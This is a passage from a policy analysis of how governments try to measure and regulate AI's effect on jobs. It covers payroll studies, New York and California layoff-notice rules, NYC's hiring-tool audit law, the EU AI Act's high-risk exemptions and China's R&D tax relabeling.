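The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large Census survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in the household survey, too little to distinguish from zero. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at about 23 points in one source and 21 in the other. They differ most in education,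 health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the household survey may explain some of the difference, but the payroll data still don't justify applying the 19% figure to the whole economy.

Anthropic's labels have a similar problem, because Claude's users are not representative of workers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares eleven measures of occupational exposure with employment in 22 broad groups of occupations. None of the measures from AI platforms had a correlation above 0.33 with employment. Anthropic's measures correlate with one another at more than 0.85, but at only 0.43 to 0.79 with measures from Microsoft, OpenAI and a population survey. Adjusting for the makeup of the workforce also nearly halved the relationship between exposure and the government's projections of job growth.

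Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding on exposure held up when they repeated the analysis with five other measures, including one that Tomlinson and colleagues built from Bing Copilot conversations. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 10% to 13% each time. The researchers can't run this check for automation, because those labels come only from Claude. Some occupations also appear too rarely in the data for their labels to mean much. In the fifth of occupations with the lowest augmentation shares, the average occupation accounts for 0.01% of conversations. The results were similar when they left out the rarely seen occupations.

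### What happens inside a firm

Comparisons within a single firm would matter most to a regulator, but they are the least stable part of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The study compared more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, so that a slump affecting the whole firm could not explain a difference between them. In August 2025, the researchers estimated that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen by about 12% relative to the least exposed. They have since improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in some missing titles. With the original rules for choosing firms, the estimated fall is now about 5% and no longer distinguishable from zero. With looser rules, it is about 7% and statistically significant. The estimated fall for the second most exposed group has stayed between 10% and 13%.

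They also can't tell which firms use AI, because ADP removes the firms' identities, so they instead grouped states by how much people there use Claude. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. Those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

Studies with data on AI adoption have reached different conclusions. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reviews several of them. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that American firms adopting generative AI hired fewer junior workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no decline among early-career workers in Denmark that they could attribute to adoption. Another study linked adopting Copilot, a coding assistant, to more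 hiring of entry-level software engineers.

Government records are also inconclusive. Lee Tucker, using Census Bureau data on industries and states, found that early-career hiring fell in industries exposed to AI right after ChatGPT's release. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) says some of that decline may have started earlier, and cites research finding that employment rose at the sector level. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain.

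The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't misses any effect AI has on the second group. A law firm without AI might stop recruiting trainees because it expects to buy AI next year, or because it is losing clients to a rival that already has it. If the rival also cuts hiring, the comparison could show no effect. Firms also often adopt AI because they are growing, which can make AI look better for jobs than it is. Comparing occupations includes the effects on firms without AI, but it also includes the effects of everything else that has happened to each occupation.

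### The people nobody hired

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could also see whether young workers were leaving exposed jobs or failing to get them. They counted a hire when someone appeared on a firm's payroll who had not been there the month before, and a separation when someone disappeared from it. Separations fell after 2022. Among young workers, the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, so the employment gap came from hiring. In the simulated labor market in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, more of the job losses also came from reduced hiring than from layoffs. According to Meng and Chen, Anthropic's study also found the weakness in the number of people moving into work.

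Layoffs may matter more in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

The support company could shrink from 100 agents to 80 in the same way. If 20 agents quit over a year and the company doesn't fill their posts, nobody loses a job. The people who would have taken those posts don't know it, so none of them can complain to an inspector. The company may only have noticed that it was coping without new staff, without ever deciding to replace anyone.

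An inspector could compare a company's hiring with previous years, but hiring has fallen since 2022 across all age groups and levels of exposure to AI, so a company that hired fewer people would look like most others. The payroll studies can at best estimate how many people would have been hired without AI across large groups of workers, not at a single company.

The inspector also could not use the company's occupation to fill the gap. About 30% of the most exposed fifth of occupations had more young workers in 2026 than in 2022, while about 40% of the least exposed fifth had no increase. A tax that assumed exposed occupations were losing young workers would fall on many employers in occupations that were gaining them.

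A rule aimed at dismissals would miss most of the change in these records and could add to it. If the support company had to pay when it laid off an agent because of AI, but not when it left a post empty, it would have one more reason to wait for people to quit.

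## Asking employers to declare it: layoff notices in New York and California

Governments already make employers announce large layoffs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires companies with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' written notice. According to *SB 951* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the act covers plant closings that affect 50 or more people, layoffs of 50 to 499 people that make up at least a third of a site's full-time staff, and any layoff of 500 or more. Some states add their own rules. Since employers have to fill in a form anyway, adding a question about the cause looks like an easy way to find out how many jobs AI is replacing. New York tried this in 2025.

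### New York's checkbox

In January 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's Department of Labor to collect more information from employers that file WARN notices. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. The department asks any employer that ticks it to name the technology.

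By May 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The companies gave other reasons, such as economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation. In December, Giella's Newsweek article *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) still reported that none had.

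AI may have played no part in any of these layoffs. But if one in twenty of the companies had cut jobs partly because of automation and said so, about eight would have ticked the box.

Employers could also leave the box empty in good faith. The legislature did not amend the state's WARN Act to match the new form. National Law Review points out that employers may therefore not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether technology must be the only cause of the layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who heads Guardian HR, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The support company from the earlier example could lay off agents after buying its drafting tool and truthfully give "economic circumstances" as the reason, because it cut the jobs to save money.

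### What employers tell investors

Employers mention AI much more freely when they aren't filling in a government form. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the employers citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies.

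Challenger's count is national, while the checkbox covers only New York. Challenger also counts jobs, so a few big employers can account for much of the total. Block, the payments company, announced about 4,000 cuts in February 2026, which would be nearly 3% of the year's AI figure. Announced cuts also may never happen. But these differences would more easily explain a low number in New York than a zero.

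Incentives probably explain more of the gap. A layoff usually suggests that a company is struggling, and citing AI gives investors a more encouraging reason. When Dorsey cut about 40% of Block's staff, he wrote that "our business is strong" and that gross profit was still growing. He credited AI tools combined with smaller and flatter teams.

The Assembly committee cites a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers in which 59% said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The survey doesn't show how many of those jobs would have been lost anyway, because an employer can emphasize AI when it was one cause among several or had nothing to do with the decision.

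A labor department cannot reward an employer with money or faster processing for ticking the box, and ticking it may bring questions from unions, reporters or the lawyers of the people the employer dismissed. If the employer leaves the box empty, nothing happens, because nobody outside the company can easily show that the answer was wrong.

The same company could also give different answers to investors and to the state without lying to either. Oracle laid off about 30,000 people in March 2026 to help pay for AI infrastructure, according to reporting that the Assembly committee cites. It could reasonably tell investors that those cuts were about AI and still leave New York's box unchecked, because cutting staff to pay for data centers is different from replacing them with software.

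New York's and Challenger's figures can't be read as the minimum and maximum number of jobs that AI could have replaced, because Challenger's leaves out jobs that employers quietly stopped filling. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the shortfall among young workers came from reduced hiring.

### How California worded the question

California has tried to ask more precisely through Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law adds questions about automation to the notices that employers must already file under Cal/WARN, the state's layoff law. Giella says it takes effect in July 2027.

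Legislators changed the bill's causal test after a business group objected to it, and the resulting law covers more layoffs. The June 2026 version covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by AI or other automated technology. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, called this "nearly impossible to establish" and pointed to New York's empty checkboxes. The Assembly committee agreed that companies rarely have a single reason for a layoff. The bill's author, Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, then accepted the wording "in whole or in substantial part".

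New York's result only weakly supports that change. The association wrote that no notice there attributed layoffs "solely" to AI, but New York had asked whether technology contributed, an easier test to meet than California's new one. Some employers may have misread the question. Even so, more than 160 companies answered a loosely worded question and none said yes, so better wording seems unlikely to be enough in California.

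The final text, as CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) reproduces it, applies when AI or other automated technology causes layoffs by "replacing or automating employment positions". The employer must then include:

- the number, occupation and work location of the layoffs that are substantially due to the technology;
- the job functions that the technology will take over;
- the category or type of system;
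- a statement at the top that the notice is for a technology displacement.

The state's Employment Development Department (EDD) must publish a summary of these notices and a statewide summary every quarter. The law doesn't specify how large a part must be to count as substantial.

Earlier drafts would have given workers more rights. At companies with more than 100 workers, people who lost their jobs to automation would have had the first chance to bid for other positions. Employers would also have needed a good reason to dismiss them during the notice period, and would have had to name the company that made or sold the system. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group complained that these duties would not apply to layoffs of the same size with ordinary economic causes. This difference would also have given employers a reason to attribute layoffs to those causes instead. Without those duties, an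 employer that reports technology displacement faces little beyond paperwork and publicity.

Employers also risk little by leaving the technology out of a notice. According to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), a summary by the law firm Littler, SB 951 doesn't change Cal/WARN's penalties. An employer that fails to give notice owes its workers back pay for up to 60 days, or for half the number of days they worked there if that is shorter, and may also owe a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. The law adds no penalty for giving the wrong cause. A court might decide that a notice without the required details doesn't count, but an employer that warned everyone on time would have a good argument that it complied.

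California's Labor Commissioner can examine an employer's books and records in a Cal/WARN investigation. An investigator might find the contract for the software or an internal memo stating how many jobs it was expected to eliminate. Investigators have previously certified that American workers lost their jobs because of foreign trade.

An investigator could also compare the notice with what the company told investors. An executive who has publicly said AI made thousands of jobs unnecessary would struggle to explain a notice that doesn't mention AI. But the Resume.org survey suggests that some of those statements are exaggerated, so the notice might be more accurate. Companies might also respond by telling investors less, which would make Challenger's figures less useful.

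### Sixty agents and one notice

Suppose the support company has 300 agents in California and the drafting tool lets each of them handle 25% more queries. If customers send as many queries as before, the company needs 240 agents and lays off 60.

Federal law doesn't require a notice, because 60 is only a fifth of the staff. California law does, because Cal/WARN covers layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75 employees. The company then has to decide whether AI, by "replacing or automating employment positions", was a substantial cause of the layoffs.

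The company could argue that the tool automated a task, drafting, and not anyone's position. A dismissed agent could reply that 60 positions no longer exist. The law's text gives the agent some support. It requires employers to report the "job functions" that the technology will take over, so legislators seem to have considered tasks as well as whole jobs. But the law doesn't settle which description applies.

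The company could also avoid the question. If it laid off 30 agents in March and 30 in May, it would not reach the threshold of 50 within 30 days. If it waited for 60 agents to quit, it wouldn't have to file anything. The original support company, which went from 100 agents to 80, would be below the threshold even if it dismissed all 20 at once. A Reuters legal commentary (2026), published before the bill passed, warned that changes due to AI may not fit the events that trigger a Cal/WARN notice, even if they add up to significant displacement.

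California is stricter about offshoring. According to the Assembly committee, an employer that moves a call center to a foreign country must give notice no matter what share of its workforce is affected. The support company would therefore have to tell the state if it moved the agents' work to Manila, but might not have to if it gave the same work to software.

Earlier drafts of SB 951 would also have required an employer to notify the EDD when it permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. This might have covered Salesforce, which, according to the unions that supported the bill, laid off 4,000 customer support staff and stopped hiring lawyers and software engineers. The state would at least have asked employers about hiring freezes, though an employer could have avoided the duty by calling its freeze temporary.

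Legislators replaced this duty with a study. The EDD must report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028. The law lists four things the report could contain, including recommendations for a future notice about hiring, but the EDD has to include at least one, not all four. It could therefore comply by summarizing existing research, which is also on the list, without recommending anything.

### Annual reports instead of layoff notices

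New York's legislature chose a different approach that doesn't depend on a layoff. In June 2026, it passed the AI Labor Information Act by 38 votes to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The Act would apply to every publicly traded company doing business in the state and to other businesses with more than 50 employees.

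The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require these businesses to report three estimates to the Department of Labor by March 1 each year: the number of employees who lost their jobs or hours, the number who gained them, and the number of previously filled positions the business decided not to fill, each "due in full or in part" to AI. Businesses would also have to describe what they use AI for and how people oversee it.

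The Act is not yet law, as far as public reports show. In late August, its sponsors joined union leaders in asking Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Fingerlakes1.com's *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still pressing her on September 4. In December, Giella listed only the checkbox among New York's rules on AI layoffs. If Hochul signs, the first reports would be due on March 1, 2027, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*.

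| | New York checkbox | California SB 951 | New York AI Labor Information Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In use since March 2025 | Signed September 2026 | Passed June 2026, awaiting the governor |
| When employers answer | When they file a WARN notice | When they file a Cal/WARN notice | Every year |
| Role that technology must play | Contributed to the layoffs | Caused them "in whole or in substantial part" | Caused the change "in full or in part" |
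| Unfilled positions | Not covered | State study due by 2028 | Employer's estimate |
| Jobs gained | Not covered | Not covered | Employer's estimate |

The Act's main advantage is that it asks about unfilled positions. If 20 support agents quit and the drafting tool led the company not to replace them, an honest report would list 20 unfilled positions. The company that grew from 100 agents to 112 could report 12 hires. But the competitor that lost customers to that company would probably report nothing, because the competitor doesn't use AI.

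The words "in part" make the estimates hard to interpret. Suppose a company closes an unprofitable office of 200 people and has AI take over a little of their work. It could report that all 200 lost their jobs partly because of AI, or count only the five or ten whose work the software does now. The Act contains no rule for such cases, but the Department of Labor could set one because it can design a standard form.

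Senator George Borrello, who voted against the Act, raised a similar problem. He asked whether it would count if a business used ChatGPT to produce an advertisement instead of hiring someone, and said the department should survey employers if it wanted to know. The Business Council of New York State also objected to an "intensive, annual report" in its memo opposing the Act, *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*.

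The Act would work much like a compulsory survey. The department would publish totals by industry, region and size of business, which should make employers less nervous about answering. But unlike the Census Bureau's survey, the Act doesn't promise to keep individual reports confidential. An employer that worried about a leak or a future tax could report zero. The penalty of up to $500 a day is for failing to report, which an employer that reported zero would not have done. Employers also get 90 days to fix a violation.

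### When the answer costs more

Other governments are following. According to Giella, a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 ties WARN notices to whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes. In Congress, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor when they lay people off because of AI, and the department would compile the reports for the public. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the House sponsors, said the data would also cover hiring, retraining and the risk of displacement.

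These rules require employers only to provide information. Another New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would impose large costs on employers that displace workers through automation. National Law Review reports that it would cover employers with 50 or more full-time employees in the state. It defines technological displacement as the elimination of positions, or a cut in hours equal to at least a quarter of total workforce time, within twelve months. AI or other automated technology must have caused the change "in whole or in substantial part". The employer would have to give affected workers a 90-day transition with continued employment, equivalent pay or a retraining program.

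The twelve-month period would stop the support company from escaping by splitting its layoffs between March and May. But the company would also have much more to lose by admitting that AI was a cause. If the 60 agents each earned $45,000 a year, 90 days' pay would cost about $666,000, which the company could avoid by attributing the layoffs to weak demand or a reorganization. Willful violations would carry penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and violators could lose state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years. But officials would first have to prove that AI was a substantial cause, using records that the company wrote.

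California is also collecting evidence that doesn't depend on employers' explanations. In May 2026, Newsom ordered the EDD to launch a dashboard within 90 days that uses unemployment insurance data to show AI's effects on employment in different industries. Like the payroll records, though, these data can't show whether AI is the reason an industry is losing jobs.

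## A law that turned on "assist or replace": New York City's hiring-tool rule

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates automated hiring tools to expose bias, not to protect jobs. It applies only to software that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when screening people for jobs or promotions. Employers therefore have to judge how much of a decision they leave to software, whereas the question on the layoff notices is what caused a job cut. The law has been in force since July 2023, so there is now some evidence of how employers respond when their duties depend on a phrase like this.

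The phrase "assist or replace" treats assisting and replacing alike. That makes sense in a law about bias, since a skewed score can hurt an applicant whether it guides a recruiter or replaces one. The dispute is over whether a tool's use is substantial or minor. A law meant to favor augmentation would have to make a finer distinction, between assisting and replacing, and more money would probably depend on it.

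### What employers must do

An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor works out what share of each sex and racial group the tool selects, then divides that by the share for the most selected group to get the impact ratio. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, which gives women a ratio of 0.979. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. It doesn't stop an employer from publishing a very low ratio and continuing to use the tool.

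The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law's duties are light compared with a tax on automation. Many employers probably worry more that applicants' lawyers will read the audit results.

### Three tests, and how to fail them

The statute doesn't say how much help is "substantial". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, settled that in a rule it adopted in 2023. Software meets the definition if the employer does any one of these:

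- relies solely on its simplified output, such as a score or ranking, and considers nothing else;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

All three tests concern how the employer uses the software, not how the software works. Suppose the support company is hiring in New York and receives 500 applications for 50 interview slots. It buys a tool that scores each résumé from 0 to 100. If the company interviews the 50 highest scorers, its use of the tool meets the first test. If it combines the score with a recruiter's rating and weights the score at 60%, its use meets the second. If it weights the score at 49% and the recruiter's rating at 51%, its use meets neither of these two tests.

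The official weights are a poor guide to whether the recruiter or the software decides who gets an interview. Suppose the recruiter's rating counts for 51% of an applicant's total and the software's score for 49%. If the software's scores run from 0 to 100 while a hurried recruiter rates everyone between 55 and 65, the recruiter's rating can move the total by at most 5.1 points, and the software's score can move it by 49. The software then picks nearly everyone who gets an interview, despite its smaller weight.

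The company could also avoid the definition without changing any applicant's total score. Say the software's score counts for 40%, a recruiter's rating of experience for 30%, and the same recruiter's rating of the cover letter for 30%. The software has the largest weight, so the law applies. If the company averages the two ratings into one "recruiter's assessment" worth 60%, the law no longer applies. Read literally, the rule wouldn't even cover software weighted at 50% if the recruiter's assessment made up the other 50%, because neither would count for more than the other.

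Another way to avoid the rule is to use a nominal human reviewer, someone who formally makes the decision but in practice accepts what the software recommends. The company could drop the formula and have a recruiter approve the software's ranking. But if the recruiter opens only the top 50 résumés, the software alone has rejected the other 450. K.C. Halm, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, made this argument to Fleischer-Black in *NYC AI Audit Law*, a September 2023 report. So the company would have the recruiter open all 500, which would take about 83 minutes at ten seconds each.

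An employer can avoid the third test by showing recruiters the scores before they form a view, since there is then no earlier human conclusion for the software to overrule. This is arguably worse for applicants, because a recruiter who has seen a low score may never give the résumé a fair reading.

Employers responded to the wording. Paul White, who audits workforce practices at Resolution Economics, told Fleischer-Black that several clients set their audits aside after the city published its final rule in April 2023. The clients said their staff were involved enough that the tools did not replace human decisions. James Sherer of the law firm BakerHostetler had heard similar explanations. Other companies discussed not using AI for New York jobs at all, though the lawyer who reported this didn't know whether any had done so.

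These accounts are second-hand, and some of the companies may have been right. Jey Kumarasamy of Luminos Law said employers sometimes depart from the scores because the tool returned too few strong candidates or the recruiter's keywords turned out to be poor. If a company reacted to the rule by giving recruiters time to disagree with the software, it would have changed its conduct in a way that might please a government that cares about human judgment. But its careers page would look the same as that of a company that had only rewritten its weights.

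### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were complying. About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 with an audit report and 13 with a notice to applicants.

Wright and colleagues say nobody can tell whether the other 373 or so employers were breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets the definition, and if they decide it doesn't, they have nothing to file. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no posting and cannot tell whether there should have been one. They list seven possible reasons for a missing posting. The right-hand column below applies the statute and the city's rule to each.

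| Why the students might have found nothing | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool meets the definition |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the definition | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is using the tool in the meantime |
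| It had an audit done and kept the results private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends its notice to applicants by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, because they must be clear and conspicuous |

The third row matters most for any law on augmentation and replacement. An employer publishes nothing if it has honestly judged its tool to be minor, if it has added a nominal reviewer, or if it has no software at all.

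A longer search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for every published audit. By November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software scores or sorts people, but some only stores their applications, so the gap between 2% and 98% doesn't measure evasion either.

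The employers that did publish may not be typical. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues. The tools may be mostly fair, but an employer with bad results also has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of daily violations would cost at most $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost far more. One insurer, The Hartford, did publish ratios as low as 0.33 for some groups of fewer than ten applicants. Still, if a law let employers decide whether their AI replaces workers, those that reported would probably be mostly the ones with the least to lose.

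No employer had ticked New York State's layoff checkbox, but some companies placed themselves under Local Law 144, including Morgan Stanley, whose audit covered 263,064 applications. Perhaps a company that screens on that scale finds it hard to argue that people do most of the sorting. Morgan Stanley also had a good result to show, with a lowest ratio of 0.903, whereas a company that reports a layoff caused by AI has nothing flattering to show.

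### What the enforcers could see

Enforcement depended on complaints at first, but applicants are badly placed to complain. A rejected applicant cannot know whether software had 49% of the weight in the recruiter's decision or 60%. Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of DCWP, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received many complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she added that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work.

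In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes it. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". When the auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. The department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

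Better paperwork checks would have caught those 17, but not an employer that wrongly decided it was exempt, because that employer would have posted no audit to review. DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including that it interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Interviews and demonstrations would help more, because an inspector who watched a recruiter approve 50 names in a minute would have evidence, unavailable from a website, that the tool was in effect making the decisions.

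The definition has not changed. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's page on the law, still referred employers to the 2021 statute and the rule enforced since July 2023 when checked in August 2026. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists the rules the department planned for July 2026 to June 2027, covers sightseeing guides, horse-drawn cabs and hidden fees, but not hiring tools. However, the agenda isn't a complete guide, since it did not include a proposed rule on AI chatbots that the law firm WilmerHale listed in November.

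Enforcement is changing faster. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has more money, more staff and a new data-analysis division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities, and the firm advises clients to list their automated hiring tools. The department will still have to argue over what "weighted more than any other criterion" means, and employers have had three years to choose weights that could keep their tools outside that definition.

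### Europe asks the seller

The European Union's AI Act makes a comparable distinction, but the company that supplies the software decides which side its product falls on. The Act classifies certain uses of AI, including hiring, as high-risk and attaches duties to them. Under an exception in Article 6(3), according to the law firm Freshfields, a provider may declare that a system is not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions. The hiring examples in this table are illustrations, not official ones.

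| Condition in Article 6(3) | What it might cover in hiring |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Converting résumés into a standard form |
| It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete | Tidying the wording of a recruiter's finished assessment |
| It detects patterns in decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment | Pointing out later that a recruiter has become stricter |
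| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Translating documents before a recruiter reads them |

The third condition is the closest to "assist or replace". It is narrower than New York's, because even a system that just influences the assessment doesn't qualify.

The support company's résumé scorer would almost certainly not qualify. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a warning that a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it builds a picture of an individual from personal data. Scoring applicants on their fit for a job is hard to describe as anything other than profiling.

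Changing a hiring tool's weight to 49% or adding a nominal reviewer wouldn't take it out of the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), human intervention does not by itself remove a system from that category. The reasoning is that the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so the presence of a human cannot show that a system is low-risk.

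A provider might instead split its product, selling one module that extracts skills from résumés and another that compares them with the job. The draft guidelines also cover this case. According to Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, the exemptions do not apply to a system that is part of a larger one whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person. The Commission also wants all four conditions read narrowly.

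The provider still makes the first judgment, and it has an interest in the answer. It might describe a tool as preparatory and sell it to employers who use it to reject people. But unlike a New York employer, it must write down why the exemption applies before it puts the system on the market, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing that registration as part of a package to simplify the Act, but the Parliament and the member states restored it, with less information to enter.

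That duty would solve much of the null-compliance problem, because a regulator could look up every hiring product whose maker claimed an exemption and read the reasons. The regulator would still miss a provider that ignored the rules or decided its product was not for hiring.

Nobody knows yet how well this works, because the duties have not started. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them (CMS, *Guide on AI Omnibus*, 2026). They will apply to stand-alone systems, which would include most hiring software, from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into products from August 2, 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

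### Tightening the test

Supporters of tests like New York's can reasonably say that the city wrote a weak test and could write a better one. The three-part definition is in a rule, not in the statute, so DCWP could amend it without a City Council vote. DCWP already revised the definition between its first and second drafts, and Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying influenced the result. A new version could count any software that rejects applicants before a person reads their applications, which would settle Halm's question. It could also adopt the European position that adding a person changes nothing.

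The other argument is that documentation creates records an inspector can check, even when the first answers are self-serving. Hiring software usually stores each applicant's score and outcome. If the support company said its recruiter had 51% of the weight, an inspector could count how often the recruiter and the software each prevailed when they disagreed. This works only if the recruiter rated applicants before seeing the scores, so the rule would have to require that order. Counting how many top scorers got interviews would be less fair to the company, since a recruiter might honestly agree with a good tool.

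Employers would have to keep such records honestly. Gerchick and colleagues noticed companies replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. They recommend a central public archive. DLA Piper advises employers to record how they use each tool, but also suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which could keep the findings from a regulator.

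Tightening the rule would help a bias law more than a law that favors augmentation. New York could end most of the argument by covering every tool that influences who gets an interview, though some of the audits would be unnecessary. A tax on replacement with coverage that broad would also fall on software that helps recruiters do their job. The tax would therefore still have to distinguish helping recruiters from replacing them, and an employer could avoid it by adding 83 minutes of a recruiter's time.

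## When a label earned money before: research tax credits and trade adjustment aid

Employers that kept their hiring tools outside New York City's definition avoided a yearly audit and perhaps some awkward publicity. With a tax on replacing workers, much more money would depend on the label. Governments have tied money to labels before. Many cut taxes for firms that do research, which gives firms a reason to describe ordinary spending as research. For sixty years the United States also ran a program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, and officials had to determine why each group had been laid off.

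### China's research threshold

After a 2008 reform, China taxed most companies' profits at 25% but charged certified high-tech companies only 15%. To qualify for this program, known as InnoCom, a company had to spend at least 3% of its sales on research and development (R&D) if its sales were above 200 million yuan, 4% if they were between 50 and 200 million, and 6% if they were lower.

Suppose a company had sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 50 million and R&D of 29 million, or 2.9% of sales. Spending another million yuan on R&D would take it to 3% and save it 5 million in tax. If it could relabel a million yuan of existing expenses as R&D, it would get the same tax saving without spending the extra million.

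Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies bunched just above the thresholds, and each size group did so only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned companies, which already paid low tax rates before the reform, began bunching at 3% only in 2008. That pattern is hard to explain without the tax cut. Chen and colleagues estimate that in 2011 the program raised reported R&D by about 25% among large companies near the threshold, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

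Some of that increase was other spending relabeled as R&D. Chinese accounting rules place R&D inside a broader category, administrative expenses, which also contains office salaries, business travel and office equipment. If a company calls a business trip research, its R&D goes up and its other administrative expenses go down by the same amount. Chen and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in those other expenses at each size group's threshold. The drop was 0.8% of sales among large companies, 1.3% among medium ones and 1.4% among small ones. For large companies, that is about a quarter of the 3% they needed. No group showed a drop at another group's threshold.

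Relabeling may not explain the whole drop, since a company might really cut its travel budget to pay for research, or start recording research it used to overlook. Chen and colleagues also modeled how much real research each company chooses to do and how much spending it relabels, and fitted the model to data on large companies. They estimate that 24.2% of the R&D that participating companies reported was relabeled spending. The share ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth, and companies with poor research opportunities relabeled most. Assuming that a quarter of the drop was genuine barely changed the model's other estimates.

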